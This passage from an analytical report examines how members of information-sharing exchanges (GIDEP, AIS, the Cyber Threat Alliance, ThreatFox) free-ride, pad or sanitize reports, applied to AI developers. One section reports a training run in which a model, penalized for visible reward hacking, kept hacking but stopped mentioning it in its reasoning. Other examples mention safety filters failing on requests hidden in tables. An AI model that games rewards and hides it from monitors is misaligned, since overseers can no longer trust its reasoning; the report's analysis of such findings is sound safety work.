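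Some firms rarely report even when they can do so anonymously. According to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*, independent distributors and test laboratories accounted for about 80% of reporting to ERAI that year, while manufacturers of components and finished equipment accounted for about 5%. Component makers may see fewer counterfeits because they have little reason to buy their own products on the open market. Equipment manufacturers filed a third of the GIDEP reports that GAO counted, so a firm that rarely reports to one exchange may be active in another.

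Contractors as a group contributed roughly in proportion to their use, writing 92% of the counterfeit reports and making 96% of the downloads. Government agencies restricted 29 of their 43 reports to government readers, so contractors could not act on them.

GAO lists all four of its recommendations as implemented, three of them through a 2022 instruction that specified who oversees reporting. A 2019 rule had already extended mandatory reporting to contractors of other federal agencies and to serious defects in widely used parts. But according to JD Supra, a legal news site, the rule did not extend the 2012 law's protection to those new cases, and a report of a counterfeit might count as credible evidence of fraud. Contractors could reasonably see this as a reason not to report.

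Reporting has stayed low. In Olness's charts, members filed at most 45 counterfeit reports and 100 defect reports in any year from 2019 to mid-2024. Even if every report came from a different organization, fewer than 3% of the current membership would have reported a problem in any year. Some of the rest contribute engineering data or notices of discontinued parts, which GIDEP also collects.

### The case for lurkers

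A member that rarely contributes can still help prevent harm, which is the purpose of an exchange, by reading a warning and fixing a fault. The 2019 rule even requires contractors to check GIDEP reports so that they do not deliver bad parts to the government. Other members may benefit too. The organizations in the Swiss exchange run connected infrastructure, so an attack that one of them stops is less likely to reach the others.

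An extra reader of a safety report does not make it less useful to other members, whereas each download on Gnutella occupied a connection that someone else might have wanted. The main drawback of an extra reader is the added risk of a leak, which matters more for an unpatched fault than for a defective bolt.

Small members often have nothing original to report, but they can confirm what others find. If Arbor reports that its filter fails on requests hidden in tables, and Ginkgo replies that its own does too, the other members learn that the fault is probably widespread. Ginkgo's reply may be more useful than a new report on a minor problem, yet the participation rate doesn't count it. Adar and Huberman gave similar credit to Gnutella users who shared no files but whose computers passed on other people's searches, though they warned that a network gains less and less from each additional member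 of this kind.

Some members who seem silent share information privately. In the Swiss exchange, a manager could choose to share with the center's staff, with selected peers in the same industry or with everybody. After exchanging a few messages, managers would often meet for lunch to discuss the details. A count of reports sent to the whole group would miss nearly all of this.

These arguments are weaker for a large firm that competes with the contributors. Such a firm probably has findings of its own, and it gains an advantage when its rivals bear the burden of reporting. Its silence may also discourage others from sharing. In the Swiss survey, managers who expected help in return shared more, and a large member that only reads gives them less reason to expect that help.

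### When silence is evidence

In Dye's model, suspicion of a silent member depends on the chance that it has a finding at all. An exchange can estimate that chance from the member's size. Let λ be the number of findings that a member of that size would normally have in a year. If findings turn up independently of one another, the chance that it has none is:

**e^(−λ)**

Suppose members of the ten-member exchange typically have one finding a year for every 100 engineers. Ginkgo has 50 engineers, so λ is 0.5 and it has a 61% chance of a year with no findings. Fir has 600 engineers, so λ is 6 and its chance is about 1 in 400. Both sent nothing, but a lack of findings is a much less plausible explanation for Fir than for Ginkgo.

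To decide from this how suspicious to be, the exchange also needs to estimate how common withholding is. Suppose one member in five withholds everything it finds and the rest report everything.

| Findings expected (λ) | Chance that an honest member is silent | Chance that a silent member is hiding a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 11% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 79% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 99% |

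A small member's silence is easier to judge over a longer period. Ginkgo would normally have three findings in six years, so six years of silence would be as suspicious as one silent year from a firm with 300 engineers.

These percentages imply more certainty than an exchange would have in practice. Findings tend to cluster because one new attack can expose several faults at once, so empty years are more common than the formula implies. Small firms also run fewer security systems, so they may have fewer findings per employee than large firms. The normal rate is uncertain too, because an exchange sees only what members report and must estimate what they withhold. In a large exchange, some honest members will look guilty by chance. Among 1,000 honest members that each expect three findings a year, about 50 will have none in a given year.

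When a large member reports little, its size is therefore a reason to check other records, which may show whether it had more to report. The Defense Logistics Agency supplies about 90% of the US military's repair parts and runs about 13,000 tests a year, yet it filed only nine counterfeit reports with GIDEP in five years. GAO checked a separate Navy database and found 268 entries that defense bodies had labeled as suspected counterfeits. The agency was responsible for deciding whether to report 148 of them to GIDEP, but GAO could link only one of the 148 to a report the agency had filed. Some of those suspicions may have proved false, but others probably should have been reported.

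Even there, the agency was not simply benefiting from other members' work, because it often reported suspect parts as defective and waited for a criminal investigation before calling them counterfeit. The Air Force's lack of reports is less suspicious because it rarely buys parts directly and its contractors reported on its behalf. In both cases, the report counts helped identify which members to examine, but only the organization's purchasing arrangements and internal records could explain the missing reports.

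## Reports that raise the count and add little

An exchange that starts checking on silent members gives them a reason to send something, and trivial contributions are the easiest to send. A firm can forward unreviewed output from its security software, report the same item several times, or copy items from a public feed.

According to a 2018 commentary in Dark Reading, a security news site, many organizations join a sharing group as a formality and have no internal process for deciding what they could contribute. When the group enforces its guidelines, they send internet addresses and domain names automatically, with little context and sometimes recycled from another source. Other members cannot tell what applies to them and lose interest. The commentary offers no measurements, but federal auditors found several of the same problems in a large US sharing program.

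### How counting reports discourages useful ones

Suppose Arbor's security team can copy 20 items an hour from public feeds, or spend ten hours investigating an incident and writing it up. If the exchange counts every report as one, an hour of copying adds 200 times as much to Arbor's total as an hour of investigation.

Economists call this a multitask problem. When people have several tasks but are rewarded for the one that is easy to measure, they shift effort to it from the others.

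Let x be the hours a week that Arbor spends copying and y the hours it spends investigating. Copying produces reports at an hourly rate a, and investigation at rate b. The exchange gives a reward r for each report, such as better standing in the group. Arbor also values each hour of investigation at m for its own reasons, such as the hope that others will help it in return. The burden of this work on Arbor is x²/2 + y²/2 + s·x·y, so each extra hour is harder to spare than the last. Here s, between 0 and 1, measures how much one task interferes with the other.

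Arbor adds hours to each task until one more hour costs as much as it brings in:

**x + s·y = r·a**

**y + s·x = m + r·b**

Solving for the hours of investigation gives:

**y = [m − r·(s·a − b)] / (1 − s²)**

This holds once the reward is high enough for Arbor to copy anything. Above that level, a higher reward reduces investigation whenever s·a is greater than b. The table uses a = 20, b = 0.1, s = 0.5 and m = 10.

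| Reward per report (r) | Hours copying | Hours investigating | Copied reports a week | Careful reports a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 133 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 266 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 399 | 0.01 |

At the highest reward, Arbor's team works twice as long, sends about 400 times as many reports and almost stops investigating. An exchange that cannot measure useful work may therefore do better to offer no reward for reporting than to reward the number of reports. It would then depend on members' own motives for sharing.

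The result depends on both tasks needing the same people. If a separate automated system does the copying, s is close to zero and Arbor investigates as much as before. The burden then falls on the recipients.

### What useless reports cost the recipients

If Arbor copies 20 items in an hour and each of the nine other members spends three minutes checking each one, those members lose nine hours in total. Automating the copying would save Arbor an hour but wouldn't reduce the time the others spend checking.

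Useless reports also make useful ones harder to find. Suppose Birch's analyst has time to check 80 items a week. Normally 80 arrive, eight of them useful, and the analyst finds all eight. Then other members start padding, and 400 items arrive with the same eight among them. If the analyst can't tell which to check first, they will find 1.6 useful items on average. Birch loses 80% of the benefit of its partners' good reports, even though nobody has withheld anything.

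A filter would recover most of the loss. Suppose software discards 90% of the useless items and mistakenly discards 10% of the useful ones. About 46 items remain, so the analyst can check them all and will find about seven of the original eight useful items. But a filter works only if items include details to sort by, such as the industry under attack or the software at fault, and senders often leave these out of items they have copied.

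### Five audits of Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing program (AIS) is the best-documented case of high-volume, low-value sharing. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in March 2016, and the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs it. Participants include federal agencies, companies, foreign partners, and information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Joining is free and contributing is voluntary.

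The DHS Office of Inspector General has audited the program about every two years. Its first audit, *Biennial Report on DHS' Implementation of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2017), found that DHS emphasized "timeliness, velocity, and volume" over quality and context. The system automatically filled in a fixed set of data fields, so it might omit how an attacker had exploited a weakness and what recipients could do about it.

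One agency told the auditors that it had received 11,447 indicators in 2016, of which two or three proved malicious and related to actual incidents. Checking them all by hand, at one minute each, would have taken about 191 hours, or roughly 64 hours or more for each useful one. Security software usually compares indicators with a network's traffic and people deal with the alerts, so most of the wasted time goes on false alarms. Participants complained about these and about redundant items.

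Adding context was slow because DHS analysts had to search several databases by hand. One said that reviewing a single indicator could take up to an hour. In a smaller DHS program, the Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program, analysts went back to the companies for details and gave recipients more to act on. That program's collection contained only 6,151 of the roughly 10.3 million items counted in 2024.

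An executive order had directed DHS to increase the volume, timeliness and quality of the information it shared. Quality is by far the hardest of these to measure, so the multitask argument may explain the agency's behavior better than it explains the participants' behavior.

The next audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), found that only 2 of 188 participants submitted anything in 2017 and only 9 of 252 in 2018. The auditors also asked 17 participants about quality. Eleven said the indicators lacked the background they needed to choose a response, and six said they had to add information from other sources. Five called the program effective or helpful.

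CISA had too few people available to fix this. It had no dedicated staff for AIS in 2017 and 2018, and the program's manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.

CISA then reported a jump to about 12 million indicators in 2020. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not validate the number. CISA's staff had no direct access to the indicator databases after losing their reporting dashboard in 2018, and officials said the system could not confirm how many distinct indicators it had shared. They also gave the auditors two contradictory diagrams of the data flow.

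Quality had barely improved. Most indicators still lacked context, and some pointed to internet addresses and files known to be harmless. A recipient that trusts such an indicator may block legitimate traffic. The lack of context was partly due to the design of AIS, which restricted some of the fields that could have held it and left others optional.

The fourth audit came out in 2024. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and indicators fell by 93%. CISA had paused its promotion of AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and one major organization learned of the program only through its own research. CISA could not say what AIS cost.

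The fifth, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives yearly totals that include defensive measures, such as rules for blocking an attack.

| Year | Participants | Items counted (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
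| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, but the number of items fell by only 15%. In 2023, one rose while the other fell.

### What the AIS totals can show

A single partner caused each of the two largest swings after 2020. The total fell in 2022 when a federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped sharing. It rose in 2024 because of a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passes on indicators as its customers contribute data. The platform supplied 89% of the public collection, which all participants can read, and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

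The totals also count many items more than once. The 2018 total of 4,407,831 equals the 407,831 indicators that the DHS Office of Inspector General had reported for private participants plus a round 4 million for federal agencies, but the federal figure already included the private one. In 2024, the new partner's shares of the public and federal collections each come to about 4.4 million items. It probably sent one set of items that appeared in both collections and was counted twice.

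A total like this can also distort judgments of cost. CISA spends about $1 million a month on AIS. At that rate, each item counted would have cost about $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024. The addition of one company would therefore make the program seem ten times as efficient.

Neither of the large swings is evidence of free-riding. The Record reports that the federal agency left over unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS, and according to the 2025 audit, it stopped participating altogether. The private platform's share of the total doesn't show how valuable its contributions were. The totals also include commercially available threat information and the government's own indicators, which AIS distributes alongside participants' contributions.

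The submission counts are better evidence of lurking, since about 99% of participants sent nothing in 2017 and 96% in 2018. But they had no need to hide that they weren't contributing, and many had innocent reasons. Smaller agencies and companies could email a report but lacked the staff to convert it into the format AIS required. Some federal agencies told CISA that they could not yet produce anything unique, and others preferred to share only within government.

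AIS sets no minimum contribution, so participants also had little reason to pad their submissions. The audits show that a large volume of indicators can have little value, but they are not evidence that participants sent trivial reports on purpose.

CISA has since tried to make the volume easier to handle. An upgrade in March 2022 added fields for context and an "opinion" value, which the agency attaches to each indicator that participants submit. According to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*, recipients can use this value to decide what to investigate first. Officials told the auditors in 2025 that participants were troubled less by the volume than by how hard it was to filter and sort, as in Birch's case.

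The auditors had asked in 2022 for a formal process to verify the number of indicators. CISA offered the opinion value instead, and the auditors rejected it as unresponsive. A reliable total matters for oversight, but the opinion value is probably more useful to an analyst with four hours a week.

Participants' views of the improved system are hard to judge because only ten of the 135 participants the auditors asked for feedback for the 2025 audit replied, all of them private. Those they interviewed found AIS useful, but participants who had given up on the program would have been less likely to reply.

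### A quota that rewards context

The Cyber Threat Alliance is an exchange among cybersecurity companies, whose products generate large numbers of indicators every day. Four companies started it informally in 2014, and it became a formal organization in 2017. Unlike AIS, it requires members to contribute.

The original rule appears in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017), an interview with the alliance's president, Michael Daniel. Each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An observable, such as a malicious address or file, earned 5 points if the alliance had not seen it before. Each piece of context, such as the group suspected of the attack or the industry targeted, earned 10.

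| What the member sends | Points each | Number needed a day |
|---|---|---|
| A new observable with no context | 5 | 2,000 |
| A new observable with one piece of context | 15 | 667 |
| A new observable with three pieces of context | 35 | 286 |

Three pieces of context therefore cut the number a member had to send by 86%. *The Cyber Threat Alliance*, by founding member Palo Alto Networks, explains that context matters because attackers reuse sequences of steps that have worked before. A defender who knows the whole sequence can still stop an attacker who gets past the first barrier.

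The rule also stopped rewarding members for sending an observable that another member had already sent. But "new" meant new to the alliance, so an item copied from a public feed could still earn points if no member had submitted it yet.

Daniel expected the scoring to become more sophisticated as the alliance learned what its members valued. *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice* (Jenkins, 2022), a presentation by the alliance's chief analytic officer, describes scoring that rewarded timeliness as well as context. Members had to stay above a threshold score to access the shared data. The alliance regularly reviewed data quality, and members could not submit anonymously, so a company that sent poor data would be known for it.

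Rewarding timeliness may correct a weakness in a daily quota. A company that finds 15,000 points' worth of material on Monday has a reason to save a third of it for Tuesday, when it might find less. If late items earn fewer points, the company has less reason to save them.

Members could still game such a rule in other ways. Some malicious programs produce a slightly different file for each victim, and a company could submit every copy as a new observable. It could also attach the same generic label to thousands of items and collect 10 points each time. The points depend on whether an item includes context, and Jenkins notes that members' automated processes often don't use that context.

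Jenkins writes that there are "no free rides" in the alliance, a claim about its own rules, but says in the same presentation that no member shares everything it has and that the alliance doesn't expect members to. Some members submit only indicators they have seen at several customers, and many find it difficult to share ransomware samples or incident data. A security company can meet a quota from its routine output and keep its most valuable findings to itself, so the rule is more reliable at preventing lurking than withholding.

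The alliance also publicizes its volume. When it announced its 100 millionth shared observable, SC Media asked Daniel how to answer a security chief who says, "That's a nice round number, but what do I do with it?" Daniel replied that no single company sees every sign of an attack, so companies can no longer compete just by knowing something that others don't.

A quota suits an exchange whose members find thousands of things a day, but it forces honest members to pad their reports when findings are rare. Fir, the developer with 600 engineers, would average six findings a year. If the exchange required six reports a year, Fir would fall short in about 45% of years by chance alone, and would have to send something trivial or lose access. AI developers that share newly found weaknesses are probably more like Fir than like a security company.

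### Credits without a quota on ThreatFox

ThreatFox, a free platform launched by the Swiss project abuse.ch in March 2021, rewards contributors but lets anyone download its indicators without contributing or opening an account. In *Building Collaborative Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Jollès, Gillard and colleagues (2023) studied its data up to July 2022, when the platform held 767,396 indicators from anonymous users and 106 named contributors. About 10% of users had supplied around 98% of the indicators.

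A user earns credits for each indicator they contribute, and more if another user has requested it. The credits only determine the user's place on a public list of the "richest reporters".

The extra credits for answering requests encourage contributors to send what somebody needs. Of 105 requests, 62 received at least one answer. Contributors sent 80% of the domain names linked to Formbook, a family of malicious software, while a request for them was open. Jollès and colleagues warn that an ongoing attack could have prompted both the request and the answers, so the credits may have had little effect in this case.

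They also consider the system limited because users cannot create a particular indicator on demand and can answer a request only with indicators they already have or happen to receive. This is an advantage in an exchange where withholding is a concern, because the aim is to get members to hand over what they already have.

It is unclear whether people care about symbolic credits. Reputation had no clear link to sharing in the Swiss survey, but Jollès and colleagues cite a Wikipedia experiment in which symbolic badges increased both the number of new contributors who stayed active and how much they contributed. Volunteers who enjoy public recognition may respond to a leaderboard more than employees who need a lawyer's approval to share anything do.

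ThreatFox's early growth is also hard to interpret. In its first 111 days, each doubling of the time since launch multiplied the total number of indicators by almost six. Jollès and colleagues suggest that contributors may have been transferring items they had already collected. If so, the surge would be a poor measure of how fast contributors were finding new threats, though the items may still have been useful to readers.

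Jollès and colleagues recommend awarding credits for exclusivity, which would make copying from public feeds unprofitable. They also suggest recording how often other users detect an attack with each indicator. At present, contributors rate their own confidence in what they send, and these ratings may be biased.

### When software can write the reports

AI tools make padding easier. Arbor could have a language model write 5,000 variations on the long-conversation weakness that its rivals already know about, and submit each one as a separate report. It could also turn one minor incident into several long, well-organized accounts. Length and polish used to be some evidence that a person had worked on a report, but recipients can no longer rely on them.

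In the earlier model, investigation stops altogether when the reward per report reaches m/(s·a − b), which is about 1 when Arbor can copy 20 items an hour. If a tool lets it produce 200 an hour, this threshold falls to about 0.1. A reward for volume that was harmless before could then end careful reporting. But AI tools can also speed up investigation. If an hour of investigation produced ten times as much and were worth ten times as much to Arbor, the threshold would return to about 1.

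Recipients can use the same tools to remove duplicates and sort the rest, but no tool can recover details the sender left out. An exchange could also group reports by the fault they describe before counting them. Arbor's 5,000 variations would then count as one finding that everybody already had.

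## Reports stripped of what others need

A sanitized contribution describes a real discovery, so an exchange can't dismiss it as padding, and the sender may have had a good reason for every cut. But the other members need to be able to act on what remains, and whether they can depends on which details the sender removed.

### What each cut prevents

A full account of a failure contains six kinds of detail, and recipients use them for different decisions.

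| Detail removed | What the recipient can no longer decide |
|---|---|
| Who had the failure | Whom to ask for more, and how far to trust the report |
| Which system failed | Whether the report applies to anything it runs |
| Cause | Where to look for the same fault in another form |
| Severity | What other work to postpone |
| Conditions for reproducing the failure | How to test its own system, and whether a repair has worked |
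| Remedy | Which repair to try first |

Recipients can reconstruct some of the missing details. If Arbor sends Birch the requests that got past its filter but not how often they worked, Birch can try them on its own chatbot and measure its own failure rate, which is more useful to it than Arbor's. If a report gives the cause of a fault but omits the remedy, the recipient's engineers can often guess it.

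The conditions are much harder to reconstruct, because each missing condition multiplies the number of possibilities to test. If a filter fails in a fraction f of attempts, the chance that n attempts all miss the failure is:

**(1 − f)^n**

Suppose the filter fails 10% of the time when a user puts a request for malicious software into a table. Birch then needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

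| What Arbor's report leaves out | Attempts Birch needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 |
| The format (20 candidates) | 580 |
| The format and the type of request (10 candidates) | 5,800 |
| Both of these and the failure rate, which could be as low as 1% | 59,800 |

Birch could automate even the longest of these searches, but only if it thought to put tables on its list. If it found nothing, it would not know whether its filter was sound or it had looked in the wrong place.

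### A training mistake that Google published

AI developers train models partly by automatically scoring their attempts at tasks. A model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. One way to catch this is to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts that appeared in the model's reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

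The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of cases in which the model hacked silently rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those features reasonably reflect how often the model hacked, silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). A developer that watched only for hacking-related terms would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

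Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence in the first run. This shows that the model's reasoning remained a better guide to what it was doing in the second run, but not that it hacked any less. The run with the mistake was small and not part of any production model.

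Other developers could use this information because they can make the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at a rival company ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). It warns that developers may then overlook misbehavior or wrongly judge it unintentional. If they use the affected model's reasoning to start training a new one, the new model may partly inherit the tendency to hide its thoughts.

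Google published the detail. The two scrubbed versions below are invented examples of what a less open company might have sent to an exchange.

A trimmed version might read: "A developer found that a training penalty for shortcuts had also covered a model's written reasoning. The model began to mention its shortcuts less often. The developer has corrected the mistake."

A bare version might read: "A developer identified and resolved an issue in which a training incentive reduced a model's transparency."

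| What Birch could do | Google's account | Trimmed version | Bare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether its own penalties cover written reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeat the mistake in a small test run | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Judge the urgency without running a test | Yes | No | No |
| Learn that hacking can rise while talk of it falls | Yes | No | No |
| Learn that hiding the reasoning from the penalty keeps it informative | Yes | No | No |
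| Rule out an effect on the sender's production models | Yes | No | No |

The trimmed version is still useful because it names the cause. Birch knows what to investigate and could recover some of the missing figures by running its own experiment. But Birch might not bother, because nothing in the report indicates that the effect is large.

The bare version is just as accurate, but it could also describe a model that had stopped citing its sources. Birch has no reason to connect it with penalties or written reasoning, and would probably file it without following up.

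### Good reasons to remove detail

Companies usually give one of five reasons for removing detail. Each can justify some cuts, but companies can often address the concern behind it while leaving recipients more of the information they need.

| Reason | What it can justify removing | A less damaging way to meet the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Names, account details, users' messages | Replace each name with a consistent code, or rewrite the message |
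| Liability | Statements about who was at fault or which customers suffered | Describe the failure without assigning blame |
| Antitrust | Prices, sales figures, release plans | Leave out the commercial facts and keep the technical ones |
| Trade secrets | Code, training data, details of a model's design | Describe the fault only as closely as rivals need to test for it |
| Dangerous content | Working attacks | Send them to one named person at each member, or use a milder example |

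When a member cuts details from a report, the exchange can check whether the cut serves the member's stated reason and whether a less damaging cut would have served it equally well.

If a company in Google's position had removed the percentages and cited privacy, the justification would fail because the percentages identify nobody. If it had cited trade secrets, it might be entitled to withhold the code that applied the penalty. It would have a much weaker case for withholding the fact that the penalty covered the model's reasoning, since rivals need to know this and it reveals little about how the company builds its models.

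Arbor has a better excuse for its vague sentence about "certain structured inputs". If its examples leaked, anyone could use them to get help with malicious software. But Arbor removed more than that risk required. It could have told the others that the problem was tables and sent the examples only to their security teams.

Some reasons for cutting details are harder to judge. A lawyer may honestly believe that a detailed account of a failure will help somebody sue, and nobody at the exchange can say how likely that is. Embarrassment is not on the list of reasons, but it probably explains many cuts that companies attribute to liability.

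The exchange also can't apply the test to a cut it doesn't know about. It could require senders to mark each gap and give the reason, for example "examples withheld: dangerous content". Recipients would then know that examples exist and could ask for them. A sender could still give a false reason, but the exchange's staff could question it. If a sender cited trade secrets in every report, including those about a supplier's software, the staff would have good grounds to ask for the originals.

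### What US law requires and protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with several of these reasons, and it requires less removal than a cautious lawyer might suppose. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's document site, a company must check a threat indicator for personal information before sharing it. The company must remove any information that is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat and that it knows at the time concerns a specific person. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or by using a technical tool configured to remove such information.

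For example, if an attacker sends employees a fraudulent email, the sender's address is part of the threat, but the employees' names usually are not. The Act also requires official guidance on this distinction. CISA's *Non-Federal Entity Sharing Guidance under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2023) covers the kinds of indicator that are unlikely to contain unrelated personal details, and the kinds of legally protected information that are unlikely to be related to a threat.

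This rule is close to the test above because it allows companies to remove information for only one purpose. It gives them no reason to remove the cause of a failure, the conditions that produce it or the remedy.

In return, the Act reduces the legal risks of sharing. Besides limiting liability and antitrust risk, it exempts shared information from public-records requests and lets companies share without losing legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. It also restricts how regulators can use what companies share, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

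These protections cover threat indicators and defensive measures. Google's training mistake involved no attacker, so a similar report between AI developers would probably fall outside them. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the current definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI. He added that Congress should update them to include things like distillation attacks, in which an outsider trains a copy of a model on its answers.

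The evidence that the Act improved sharing is weak. Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, interviewed 16 cybersecurity practitioners and experts and concluded that the Act "did little to improve the state of information sharing". Companies had told Congress that fear of liability kept them from sharing, and Congress concentrated on liability. It did much less to ensure that companies trusted the recipients, got anything in return, or received good reports.

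Some of the obstacles that Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees described have little to do with liability. After Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance, several hesitated to share with any US agency, whatever the formal rules, partly because they feared bad publicity if it became known. Others complained about the technical work needed to connect to Automated Indicator Sharing, a program whose participants later told auditors that its indicators lacked context. Sedenberg and Dempsey also think the Act made federal sharing more cumbersome by requiring the government's portal to accept free text and emailed reports. But free text can include explanations that a fixed form leaves out, so this requirement may have helped recipients who wanted context.

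Sixteen interviews early in the law's life are too few and too early to establish how well it worked, but its recent lapses provide more evidence. If fear of liability were the main obstacle, sharing should have fallen sharply when the protection lapsed. Computer Weekly reports that the lapse in the fall of 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing. Daniel said a year later that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

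Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection, perhaps retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed. They may also have sent as many reports as before but removed more from each, which neither Daniel's impression nor a count of reports would reveal.

The Act's current extension is about to run out, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). A long-term renewal has bipartisan support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. Paul wants an amendment that would bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an issue unrelated to how companies report threats.

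### Checking whether the details are there

An exchange can check for some missing details by using a form with a field for each of the six. A simple completeness score starts at 1 and shrinks with each empty field. The penalties below are illustrative and reflect how hard each detail is to reconstruct.

| Empty field | Multiply the score by |
|---|---|
| Conditions for reproducing the failure | 0.4 |
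| Cause | 0.5 |
| System, severity or remedy | 0.7 each |
| Sender | 0.9 |

Google's account of its training mistake fills every field and scores 1. The trimmed version gives the cause and roughly describes the conditions but lacks the other four details, so it scores 0.31 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9). The bare version lacks all six and scores 0.06.

Multiplying the penalties makes each gap lower the score less when a report already has others. Leaving out the remedy lowers a full report's score by 0.3. The trimmed version also lacks a remedy, but that omission lowers its score by only 0.13. This seems about right, since a remedy is of little use to a recipient that doesn't know which system failed or how badly.

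Such a score is cheap because software can calculate it, but it is also easy to satisfy with vague entries. Suppose the sender of the bare version gives its name and completes the form like this:

- System: a large language model
- Cause: a training incentive
- Severity: moderate
- Conditions: during training
- Remedy: the incentive was adjusted

The report now scores 1, but it is no more useful to Birch than before. The entries are all true but too vague to rule much out. Requiring numbers would help with severity, but a sender could still give a range as wide as 1% to 50%.

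An honest sender that has not found the cause can also score badly. If the exchange penalized every empty field, it would encourage such senders to delay their reports or guess. The form should let senders mark an empty field as "not known yet" or "withheld", and the exchange should ask them to update the "not known yet" fields later.

The score is most useful for sending a report back while its writers still remember the details. It is little help in judging which of two complete reports is better. For that, someone has to read both and try to build a test from each.

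### Removing only the name

A company that mainly fears for its reputation can leave its name out of a report and keep everything else. Under the illustrative penalties, an otherwise complete anonymous report scores 0.9. ERAI's experience with counterfeit parts suggests that allowing anonymous reports can increase reporting.

But anonymity makes members less accountable. Recipients cannot ask an unknown sender what it meant, and the exchange cannot warn it about padding or expel it for sending false reports. The exchange also cannot tell which members contribute, so firms get no credit for good reports, and a firm that sends nothing can hint that some of the anonymous ones are its own. The Cyber Threat Alliance has to know who sent what because it makes access depend on each member's score.

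The exchange's staff can solve part of this problem by recording the sender's name and hiding it from the other members. They can then count contributions, pass on questions and tell recipients whether two similar reports come from the same firm. The sender has to trust the staff, and a leak or a court order could still reveal its name.

Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small group. When Birch reads an anonymous report in a ten-member exchange, nine firms could have sent it. If the report mentions speech recognition and only two of those firms sell speech products, Birch has an even chance of guessing right. To stay hidden, the sender would have to remove any mention of the affected system as well, and perhaps of any training method that rivals would recognize. The few companies that build the most advanced AI models would have this problem with almost any detailed report.

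### Sending the full report to fewer people

A firm that fears leaks can also share full detail with fewer recipients. Sedenberg and Dempsey describe a tradeoff between trust and size in security sharing. The financial sector's ISAC began with security staff who knew each other and whose banks depended on one another to complete trades. By October 2017 it had 7,000 members, and eight of the largest US banks had formed a smaller group, one of about two dozen such groups within the ISAC or associated with it.

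The US government has done something similar with classified information about threats. Its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program passed this information to three telecommunications companies and one other contractor. They used it to protect their many customers, though few people saw the details.

Sending a full report to a few members can do more good than sending a vague one to everyone. In the earlier example of Arbor's filter, the full report had a usable detail of 0.9 and the vague sentence 0.1. If the finding is equally relevant to all nine other members, sending the full report to one of them does as much good as sending the vague sentence to all nine. Arbor could also give the full report to three members it trusts and a trimmed one to the other six.

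The firms left out are likely to be small or new, and may be the ones least able to find the fault themselves. A private group can also draw the best reports away from the main exchange. The exchange's operator would see only that its largest members were sending less. If the full report must go to a few members first, the exchange could ask the sender to set a date for releasing it to the rest, such as the day the first recipients finish their repairs.

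## Findings shared after their value has faded

Late contributions are easy to excuse. The firm did share its finding, and it can usually say that its investigation took longer than expected.

### Why a firm would wait

A firm that shares a finding gives up an advantage over its rivals. If it waits, it keeps the advantage while it lasts and may still get credit for a thorough report afterwards.

Meanwhile, the finding loses value to everyone else. A simple way to describe this is exponential decay:

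**V(t) = V₀e^(−λt)**

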